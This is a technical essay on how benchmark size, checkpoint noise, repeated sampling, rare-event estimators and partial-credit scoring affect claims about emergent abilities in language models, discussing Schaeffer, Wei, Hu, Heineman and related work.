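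The models may also have differed in training as well as size. Schaeffer and colleagues call them the "InstructGPT/GPT-3 family". InstructGPT models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, using human feedback. The paper doesn't specify which version they queried at each size. If the amount or type of extra training differed between sizes, the curve combines the effects of scale and training.

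The experiment also left out most of the models behind the published claims. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not test them on new problems. A model ladder, a series of models trained the same way at increasing scale, would allow a cleaner version of the experiment if its developers released every model. Researchers could then choose closely spaced sizes and test them on as many addition problems as needed.

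### Noise that more problems cannot remove

Random variation can hide successes, but it can also create apparent jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and results from about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though the product of those figures is 88,000. Either way, anyone who searches that many curves for jumps should expect to find some by chance.

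Adding test questions makes flukes caused by the choice of questions less likely. But a model's ability also fluctuates slightly during training, so a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, can score higher or lower than the one saved just before it. The final model is the last checkpoint. A very long test can measure that checkpoint precisely without showing whether its score is typical of the end of training.

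Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured these fluctuations on 30 benchmarks, using several hundred open-weight models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the accuracy of models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points.

If the variation between checkpoints follows a bell curve, a range of 1.7 points over 30 checkpoints implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. For a model that scores 40%, the random error from the choice of questions falls to 0.4 points at about 15,000 questions. Adding more questions beyond that would mostly reduce the smaller source of error. The number of questions at which this happens may be higher, because some of the variation between checkpoints comes from borderline questions flipping between right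 and wrong, and that part averages out on a longer test.

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks let developers draw reliable conclusions from small models. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between the scores of any two comparable models, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. Both are divided by the average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

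$$\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}\,/\,\bar m_{\text{ckpt}}},$$

where $m_j$ and $m_k$ are the final scores of two models, $\bar m$ is the average over all the models, and $\bar m_{\text{ckpt}}$ is the average over the checkpoints. They chose checkpoint noise because it costs nothing extra to measure and closely tracks the variation between repeated training runs.

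Their main test used models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor of how often this held on a benchmark, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

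They also fitted scaling laws to small models and used them to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's score on each benchmark. Forecasts tended to be worse where the large model's score fluctuated more between checkpoints, and this noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in forecast error. If the score moves by a point from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast within half a point is partly lucky.

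Their results show that a shorter test can be better than a longer one. They ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 together had a higher ratio than the full set of 57. Using only those 16 improved the accuracy of decisions based on small models by 2.6%. On AutoBencher, a benchmark of machine-written questions, the best six subjects gave a 5% improvement over the full test. Some benchmarks had a higher ratio even after they cut the number of questions by a factor of ten.

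These results are compatible with the statistics of rare successes. A larger set of random four-digit additions contains more of the same kind of problem, while adding subjects to MMLU changes the mix of questions. A subject with mislabelled answers, or one on which all the models score about the same, adds noise or dilutes the differences between models. Choosing subjects by their measured ratio can also exaggerate the benefit, because some subjects will rank highly by luck.

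Heineman and colleagues suspect that poor questions are part of the problem. Twenty MMLU subjects had errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. This is only weak evidence, since we would expect about seven by chance.

Averaging a model's score over several checkpoints reduces noise. Heineman and colleagues did this for both small and large models, and the small models' rankings on the 30-benchmark average then agreed with the large models' rankings 71.3% of the time, up from 68.9%. Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced the forecasting error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. These figures used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct answer, and switching to that score from the usual marking often helped much more than averaging did. For MBPP, a set of programming problems, the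 switch raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8.

Checkpoint noise could greatly affect low success rates in arithmetic. Model B from the worked example gets 0.25% of five-token answers right. If its loss per token moved up or down by 0.1 between checkpoints, that rate would vary between 0.15% and 0.41%. Testing on a million problems would measure any one of those rates very accurately, but whether model B scored higher or lower than a neighbouring model could still depend on which checkpoint the developer released.

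## Sampling many answers to each question

A tester who has used all 8,100 two-digit multiplications can still sample more answers to each one. If the model's tokens are sampled at random, its answers vary, and the share of correct ones estimates the item's pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. One attempt at each of 164 items can detect an average success rate as low as about 1 in 164. A thousand attempts at each item lower that limit to about 1 in 164,000 without new questions.

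Sampling more answers doesn't make the questions more representative, though. Suppose a small model can solve only one in ten questions of some type, and gets those right 2% of the time, so its true average is 0.2%. A random test of 20 questions of this type has a 12% chance of including none the model can solve, and the model will then score zero however many answers the tester samples. Even with unlimited sampling, the random choice of questions gives the score a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, about two thirds of the true average.

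A pass rate also applies only to one exact wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of an unwanted answer by several orders of magnitude.

### GPT-4's HumanEval forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early use of pass rates for forecasting. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems. The researchers measured the pass rates of smaller models, each of which had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, and fitted

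$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\,C^{-\beta}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of computing operations in training, $\mathrm{E}_P$ is the average over a set $P$ of problems, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants.

Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model has pass rates of 90% and 0.1% on two problems, the ordinary average is 45%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3%. One problem with a pass rate of zero would make the left side infinite. OpenAI therefore kept only combinations of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once within "some large sample budget", whose size it didn't specify. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the others were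 almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

A successful forecast across a thousandfold gap in computation is strong evidence that pass rates can grow predictably once they are measurable. But the selection rule excludes the problems that small models never solve, which are the ones at issue in the debate over emergent abilities. OpenAI only hypothesised that the formula holds for those too.

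### PassUntil and its forecasts

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure pass rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. In their method, PassUntil, the tester samples and marks answers to an item one at a time until $r$ are correct. If that takes $K$ samples, the estimated pass rate is $r/K$. With $r=2$, an item with a pass rate of 50% takes four samples on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.01% takes 20,000, so most of the computation goes to the hard items.

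Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 to limit computation. If the model had not succeeded on an item after 100,000 samples, or 10,000 on HumanEval, they stopped. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title would therefore require unlimited computation. After 100,000 failures in a row, an item's pass rate is probably below about 0.003%.

A tester could avoid sampling by calculating the pass rate from the model's token probabilities, but would have to add up the probabilities of every acceptable answer. Hu and colleagues point out that even a single answer can correspond to several token sequences. For example, "123" can be written in at least three ways with GPT-4's tokens. Their sampling method is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, where correct guesses can hide small models' progress.

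Models could get some open-ended questions right by luck. In Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task, the model has to name a film from a row of emoji, and an answer counts as correct if the title appears anywhere in it. Some titles are common words such as "it", and models of every size produced these about equally often. Hu and colleagues removed nine such items from a sample of 50. They also removed three of 50 items from Date Understanding, another BIG-Bench task, because they required no reasoning about dates.

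They then trained two model ladders of seven sizes, from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with ordinary text. Each model saw 20 tokens of training data per parameter. If the loss on every token of the correct answer falls towards zero with the same exponent $\alpha$, the pass rate is

$$PU(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}},$$

which has the same form as the 2023 "mirage" formula for exact match. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

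$$\log(-\log PU) = \log c - \alpha \log N.$$

The measured points on HumanEval, Emoji Movie and Date Understanding lay close to such lines. Hu and colleagues fitted lines to the results of the six smaller models and predicted the score of the 2.4-billion-parameter model in two ways. For the dataset-level fit, they averaged the pass rates over all items and drew one line. For the item-level fit, they drew a separate line for each item, predicted each pass rate, and averaged the predictions.

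| Task and training data | Measured | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Item-level forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | +9% | 0.05987 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | +21% | 0.04402 | +3% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | +9% | 0.00352 | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | −9% | 0.003112 | +19% |

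Fitting each problem separately helps because problems differ widely in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models always failed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 0.8% of the time. An average over both mostly reflects the easy problem, and once that problem is nearly solved, further gains in the average have to come from the hard one.

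On hard items, too few pass rates are above zero to fit a line, so Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference answer. They worked out how loss relates to pass rate on easier items, forecast the large model's loss on the hard items, and converted it to a pass rate. The most accurate forecasts combined sampling with this continuous score.

The 0.05% error is the best of four results, and the same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie. The 0.05% figure is also smaller than the likely noise in the measurement, because sampling error alone could be as large as 0.8% of the score, even with 1,600 answers to each of the 164 problems.

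The target model was also close in scale to the models used in the fit. At 2.4 billion parameters, it was only 1.6 times the size of the largest of them and used about 2.5 times as much computation. On the two BIG-Bench tasks, it still failed more than 99.6% of the time. With one attempt at each of the 41 Emoji Movie items, as in an ordinary test, it would score zero about 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues thus found successes and steady growth that a standard test would usually miss. But they did not follow either task up to the scale where models begin to succeed often, so their forecasts on these tasks provide little evidence about the steep part of the curve.

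Individual items were also less regular than the averages. The pass rate on the easier of the two HumanEval problems jumped from 5% at 0.1 billion parameters to 35% at 0.2 billion, barely changed at 0.5 billion, and then rose to 57% and 80% in larger models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some items deviate from the law.

### How r/K overstates low pass rates

Hu and colleagues prove that $r/K$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed number of samples most probable. However, it is biased upward, so its average over many repetitions is higher than the true pass rate.

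Take $r=1$ and an item with a true pass rate of 0.1%. One run in a thousand succeeds on the first sample and records a pass rate of 100%. That rare run alone adds 0.1% to the average, which is already the full true rate. Runs that succeed on the second sample record 50% and add almost another 0.05%, and so on. Summing over all possible values of $K$ gives

$$\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{K}\right] = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p},$$

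which is about 6.9 times $p$ when $p$ is 0.001. With $r=2$, the average is a little under twice the true rate for any small $p$.

| True pass rate | Average estimate, r = 1 | Average estimate, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.20% |
| 0.01% | 0.092% | 0.020% |

The fix is to use $(r-1)/(K-1)$, which is unbiased when $r$ is at least 2. With $r=2$ it becomes $1/(K-1)$, so the correction requires no extra samples. No such correction exists for $r=1$, which is a good reason to wait for at least two successes.

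Every non-zero estimate requires a real success, so the bias doesn't undermine the finding that small models sometimes succeed. But it could distort the trend. With $r=1$, the estimates inflate low pass rates more than high ones, so improvement looks more gradual than it is. In the earlier worked example, the straight line becomes steeper but stays almost straight. The true values of $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ for models A to D are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, and the bias changes them to about 9.5, 4.2, 1.9 and 0.84. These still shrink by a nearly constant factor, about 2.2 to 2.3 instead of 2.

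Noise matters more on small tests. Suppose a test has 20 items, each with a pass rate of 0.1%. With one attempt per item ($r=1$), there is a 2% chance that the model gets at least one item right, which would raise the estimated average pass rate to at least 5%.

The HumanEval forecasts may be free of this bias. An appendix lists pass rates for the two problems described above, and every value is a multiple of 1/1,600. One value, 0.796875, cannot equal $1/K$ or $2/K$ for any whole number $K$. The values look like the share of correct answers in a fixed 1,600 samples, which is an unbiased estimate. The BIG-Bench results may still be biased, because Hu and colleagues do not say which value of $r$ they used for each task.

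### Tasks that sped up beyond the law

Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks called Unnatural In-Context Learning. Each prompt gives four examples of an odd rule, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and the model has to apply the rule to a new case. Each test had 20 items.

On five of the eight tasks, the curve of $\log(-\log PU)$ against $\log N$ bent downwards instead of following a straight line, which means that the exponent $\alpha$ grew with model size. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. Fitting the law to the small models would underestimate the performance of the larger ones, even with perfect measurements of every pass rate. The curves showed no breaks, so improvement can be smooth without being predictable from the basic law.

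On the other three tasks, at least one of the two smallest models (0.03 and 0.1 billion parameters) scored zero even with up to 100,000 samples per item. If a model fails two million times across 20 items, its average pass rate on them is probably below 1.5 in a million. Model A, which succeeds about six times in a million, would average about 12 successes in that many attempts. The small models might still succeed at some lower rate, but the experiment gives no evidence that they do.

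One common explanation for sudden abilities is that a task needs several steps, all of which must go right. Hu and colleagues prove that this cannot cause acceleration if every step follows the law. The success rates of the steps multiply, so their negative logarithms add up:

$$-\log PU(N) = \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}.$$

Suppose one step contributes 4 to this sum and improves quickly, with an exponent of 1, and another contributes 1 and improves slowly, with an exponent of 0.1. Over three successive tenfold increases in model size, the total falls from 5 to 1.19, 0.67 and then 0.51. It falls quickly at first because the first step improves, then slowly because most of what remains comes from the second step. When all the exponents are equal, the result is exactly the straight line.

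The theorem rules out multiplying steps only as the cause of growth that is faster than the law predicts. Growth that follows the law can still look sudden on an ordinary accuracy axis, as models A to D showed, and multiplying steps can contribute to that.

Their second theorem describes a mechanism that would produce acceleration. It assumes that a model contains several circuits, internal mechanisms that can each solve the task, and that the model's success rate equals that of the best one. If each circuit follows its own straight line, the model's curve follows whichever line is lowest, so it bends downwards where one circuit overtakes another.

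Suppose a weak circuit starts with $-\log PU$ at 8 and improves with an exponent of 0.1, while a better one starts at 40 and improves with an exponent of 1. The smallest model relies on the first circuit and succeeds 0.03% of the time. At ten times the size, the model relies on the second circuit and succeeds 1.8% of the time. At a hundred times the size, it succeeds 67% of the time. Someone who had measured only the first circuit would have predicted 0.6% at that size. At the starting size, the second circuit would succeed about four times in $10^{18}$ attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling would reveal it.

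Hu and colleagues fitted a version with two circuits, and it matched the data better than the straight line did. This is weak support, because the two-circuit version has four adjustable numbers while the straight line has two, and there were at most seven models per task. They describe their own test of the hypothesis as superficial.

Differences in difficulty between items could produce the same bend. Suppose a test has 20 items that all follow the law with an exponent of 1, but the loss on one of them is always a tenth of the loss on the others. Models with relative sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 could then have average pass rates of 0.7%, 3.0%, 17% and 57%. The exponent calculated from these averages rises from 0.29 to 0.62 and then 0.95, although each item's exponent stays at 1, because the average depends first on the easy item and later on the other 19. Hu and colleagues used only dataset-level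 fits for these eight tasks, reasoning that items built to test one skill might not vary much in difficulty. Publishing the pass rate of each item would let others check that.

### How success grows with more attempts

The same samples can answer another question: how likely a model is to solve an item at least once in $k$ attempts. This probability is called pass@k, and its average over a test is also known as coverage. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured it with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They drew a fixed number of samples $M$ for each item, counted the $C$ correct ones, and calculated

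$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{M-C}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k},$$

the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $M$ include a correct one. Because $M$ is fixed in advance, this estimate doesn't have the bias of $r/K$.

Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, on a single attempt, and 57% within 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, improved from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with the same increase in attempts. But all eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on less code.

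A success rate of 57% could come from hidden ability, but it could also come from repeated guessing. Someone who guesses whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 at random will almost certainly hit any particular one within 10,000 tries. MATH grades only the final answer, and many of the answers are short. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to easier school maths problems. Over 90% of the reasoning was sound, and most of it was sound even on problems that the model rarely solved. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 50 times the size of Pythia-160M, so the check doesn't show how the smaller model got its answers.

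Grading errors matter more as pass rates fall. Brown and colleagues ran solutions known to be correct through the CodeContests tests, and the tests rejected some of these solutions for 35 of 122 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the tests for 11.3% of the problems could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage $c$ often follows an approximate law, $\log c \approx ak^b$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to each model and task. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of $k$, models from the same family produced S-shaped curves with similar slopes but different starting points. So a weak model and a strong one need to multiply their attempts by about the same factor to make the same gain in coverage. Researchers have separately looked for laws that forecast pass@k from training computation.

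It is puzzling that this should be a power law. For a single item with pass rate $p$, the chance of $k$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by how pass rates vary between items. (Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also wrote the 2023 "mirage" paper.) They confirmed that individual problems follow the exponential curve, and then proved two theorems about the average:

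- If the density of items with pass rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, then $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ falls as $k^{-b}$ for large $k$.
- If $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ falls as $k^{-b}$, then the density must have that form near zero, under mild conditions.

For example, a model might get 50% of its single attempts right on each of two tests. On the first, every item has a pass rate of 50%, and ten attempts leave 0.1% of items unsolved. On the second, pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so ten attempts leave 9% unsolved and 100 attempts leave about 1%. By then the easy items have been solved, and the few that remain are very hard.

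Pythia-160M's scores on MATH show how wide this spread can be. Its average pass rate was 0.27% per attempt. If every problem had that pass rate, 10,000 attempts would solve practically all of them. But 43% remained unsolved, so many problems must have had far lower pass rates, while easier ones raised the average.

With a limited number of samples, a tester can't tell how hard the unsolved items are. After 10,000 samples, an item with a pass rate of one in a million usually looks the same as an impossible one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues address this by fitting a curve to the distribution of pass rates. They require the share of the curve below a pass rate of one divided by the number of samples to match the share of items with no successes. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual fit, or the same error with 100 to 10,000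 times less sampling. It still assumes a shape for the curve at pass rates nobody has measured, and some items might have a pass rate of zero.

A good fit doesn't identify the mechanism either, since *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives similar coverage curves from a statistical model based on memorisation.

### Estimating even rarer answers

Plain sampling requires a great many answers when the pass rate is very low. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million answers. Researchers who study rare failures of deployed models face the same problem, and since 2024 they have developed several ways to reduce the amount of sampling needed.

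Importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model that produces the rare answer more often, then corrects for the change. If the original model gives that answer a probability of 0.01% and the altered version gives it 1%, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a success. Angell and colleagues created such versions by adjusting the model's internal activity. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

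In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through writing a batch of answers, sort the partial answers into groups, copy those in sparse groups, and drop some from crowded ones. Each copy carries a smaller weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased for any choice of groups. For an event with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling. Poor groupings made the method several times less efficient than plain sampling.

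With the 14,336 samples that Liu and colleagues used, plain sampling would miss the event, and so estimate its probability as zero, in about 84% of runs. The best version of their method missed it in only 3%, but its estimates were still imprecise, with a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly rewrite the end of a text and favour versions with more of the property they are looking for. After correcting for this preference, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with the same number of generated tokens. They studied properties that vary by degree, such as how hard a text is to read. They warn that when a property is almost always absent, the method needs a smoother substitute that tracks it. Exact matches are almost always absent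 when correct sums are rare, so a tester using this method to find them would first have to design a score that gives partial credit.

When an output is very rare, the estimators can err in opposite directions. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced a test of estimating how often a given token is the model's top prediction across random prompts. Importance sampling had between a third and a half of the average error of a constant guess. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returned to this problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using transformers with one, two or four layers. Importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero, while a method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity tended to overestimate. Parulekar and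 Liu also object that the earlier comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know.

All these methods reduce the computation needed to measure particular prompts or a fixed source of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use a small set of queries to predict the highest probability of an unwanted answer to any single query in a much larger set. They convert each query's probability $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$, which is PassUntil's double logarithm with the sign reversed. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest values and extend it. When they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the maximum for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time.

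This partly addresses the problem of unrepresentative items, but only if both sets of queries come from the same source. It also predicts the most extreme item, whereas a benchmark score is an average. Jones and colleagues caution that with only ten values in the fit, a forecast can depend on which queries happened to be in the small set.

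## Changing the score instead of the test size

Exact match gives no credit for a wrong answer, however close it is, so small models rarely score and testers need many samples to detect a correct answer. The other remedy is to keep the same answers and score them differently. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the choice of score the main cause of apparent jumps, and most of their experiments change the score instead of adding questions.

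### Partial credit for wrong sums

Their replacement for exact match is token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If every digit is a token and the right answer is 8,649, an answer of 8,999 has a distance of 2. For an answer of $L$ tokens, each with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected distance is roughly

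$$L(1-p),$$

ignoring answers that are too long or too short. It changes in proportion to $p$, while exact match changes with $p^L$. The four models from the earlier worked example show the difference.

| Model | All five tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0006% | 4.5 |
| B | 0.25% | 3.5 |
| C | 5.0% | 2.3 |
| D | 22% | 1.3 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by about one from each model to the next. On a test of only 100 items, the gap between A and B on this score would be almost nine times its random error, whereas exact match needs something like a million items to detect any of A's successes. But partial credit also has a chance level. A program that writes five random digits gets about 4.5 of them wrong, the same as model A, so even a precise measurement of A's score would give no evidence that A can add.

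Much of the apparent smoothness comes from the new score rising at smaller model sizes. In the formula, answer length only shifts the accuracy curve along a logarithmic scale of model size, so the curves for a single token and a whole answer have the same shape. With the exponent of about 0.9 that fitted GPT-3's three-digit additions, a model would have to be about six times as large to reach the same accuracy on five-token answers as on single tokens. Partial credit therefore shows progress in small models that exact match misses. It can't make a steep curve gradual, and if the loss on a task falls fast enough, edit distance will also improve abruptly.

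Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance to rescore the multiplication and addition answers they had collected from the four GPT-3 models. The jumps seen under exact match disappeared, and scores improved steadily with model size. Each extra digit in the target lowered the score by a roughly constant amount instead of a constant factor. Only the scoring changed, so it must account for the difference between the two graphs. The two largest models are far apart in size, though, and rescoring can't show how models between them would perform.

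Heineman and colleagues compare the two remedies more broadly. Their continuous score is bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. They again used the models trained on 25 collections of text, and compared the ranking at 150 million parameters with the ranking at a billion. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rankings agreed for 51% of pairs under exact match, about what chance would give, and for 90% under bits per byte. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, agreement rose from 74% to 95%. By contrast, choosing the best MMLU subjects had improved decisions by only 2.6%.

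The benefit was greatest on maths and programming problems that the small models could hardly ever solve, where an ordinary test gives the least information. However, Heineman and colleagues scored both the small and the large models in bits per byte. Their result means that small models' bits per byte predict which large models will have better bits per byte, but a developer may care more about which will solve more problems.

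### Counting jumps on BIG-Bench

If a harsh score creates the jumps, they should cluster under harsh scores. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on BIG-Bench, first with a formula that flags possible jumps. Let $y_i$ be the score of the $i$th model in order of size. The emergence score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(i_{\text{best}}-i_{\text{worst}})\,(y_{\text{best}}-y_{\text{worst}})}{\sqrt{\text{median of }(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}.$$

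The emergence score divides the total improvement by the typical step between neighbouring models. Five models scoring 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60% get an emergence score of 60, while five scoring 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60% get 4. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps by this measure.

A high value only suggests a jump, so they also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei labelled by hand. The listed abilities appeared under four of the 39 scores, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for the 92% mentioned earlier.

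That figure means little without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each score. If 92% of all its tasks used those two, 92% of the jumps would appear under them even if the choice of score had no effect on where jumps appeared. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, note that BIG-Bench assigns one preferred score to each task. They kept 313 subtasks after filtering the BIG-Bench records, and the only preferred scores they mention are exact match, multiple-choice grade and ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences. Several of the other 39 scores, such as the measures of gender bias, seem to have been made for particular tasks.

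According to the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching at least in part, and only 20.9% used a score that gives partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so a real jump should have appeared under the other scores too. That helps only for tasks that have a second, less strict score. A fairer test would compare the percentage of curves that jump under exact match with the percentage that jump under each alternative. Wei and colleagues had run into the same problem when they asked which types of task were most often emergent. Their counts of emergent tasks mostly reflected which types were most common, so they switched to percentages.

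Marking the same task in two ways avoids the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with LaMDA, a family of Google models whose answers BIG-Bench had published. They took the tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and marked them again with the Brier score. For each option, this score takes the difference between the probability the model gave and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It then squares these differences and adds them up. Lower scores are better, and spreading the probability evenly over four options gives 0.75.

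In the imagined answers to the MMLU question about the list of numbers, the model that gives 28% to the correct option and 24% to each of the others has a Brier score of 0.69. The model that gives 49% to the correct option and 50% to a wrong one has a score of about 0.51. The second model is better by this measure, although only the first gets the point under multiple-choice grade.

On the LaMDA tasks, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This is better evidence than the count because it doesn't depend on how popular a score is. A smaller weakness is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose the tasks because they jumped under the first score. Some of those jumps were probably noise, especially on short tests, and jumps caused by noise tend to shrink under any second measurement.

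### Making jumps on purpose

According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, nobody had claimed that large vision models had emergent abilities, and vision researchers do not use such harsh scores. In their next experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tried to produce jumps in vision models by using those scores.

Researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a standard set of photographs. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new score, the share of test images with an error below a cutoff $c$. For some values of $c$, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

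In two further experiments, networks classified handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with network size. When a network had to classify several images correctly to earn a point, the score stayed low for small networks and rose sharply for larger ones.

These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump where there was none, but not how many of the published jumps in language models arose that way. A cutoff produces a jump only if most images cross it at about the same network size. If some images are much easier than others, the share that pass will rise more gradually.

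Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, compares this on Windows on Theory to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a few centimetres. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another score, but still concludes that not all emergent abilities are mirages.

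### Objections to the gentler scores

Barak's reason is that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of steps to go right, and people may not know the steps until a model has solved the task. If the steps are unknown, a test can't give partial credit for them. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might then not show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation can't.

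Measuring the probability of a known correct answer avoids this problem for arithmetic and exam questions. It works much less well for a long proof or a large program, because the reference answer is only one of many acceptable versions.

Wei adds that partial credit can be arbitrary. For someone who wants the sum of 15 and 23, 37 is closer to the right answer than −2.591 is, but neither is useful. Token edit distance can also be a poor measure of numerical error. If the right answer is 10,000 and every digit is a token, 9,999 has a distance of 5, the maximum for an answer of that length, although it is off by only one. An answer of 90,000 has a distance of 1, although it is off by 80,000. Wei also points out that researchers work to raise whatever a benchmark measures, which is a reason to measure what they want.

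None of this counts against using a gentler score for forecasting. Wei agrees that such a score would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match results, but in 2023 considered it an open question whether any could. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers have since used likelihood scores in small models for this purpose.

Wei's other two objections are about the data. The first concerns a BIG-Bench task in which the model converts the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols that dictionaries use for pronunciation, into ordinary spelling. Wei and colleagues plotted LaMDA's loss on this task. The loss improved slowly across small models, then the curve bent sharply at the model size where the usual score began to rise quickly. They found a similar bend on two other tasks, unscrambling words and modified arithmetic, though Wei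 describes the arithmetic curve as somewhat smoother.

A bend in the loss is hard to attribute to the scoring method. It is also roughly what the formula implies, since accuracy can rise abruptly only if the loss on the task falls fast. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might really appear suddenly.

The second objection is that scores with partial credit can jump too. Wei and colleagues scored three BIG-Bench tasks with every available metric, including BLEURT and two that count matching words and phrases, BLEU and ROUGE. LaMDA's results rose sharply at the same model size under every metric.

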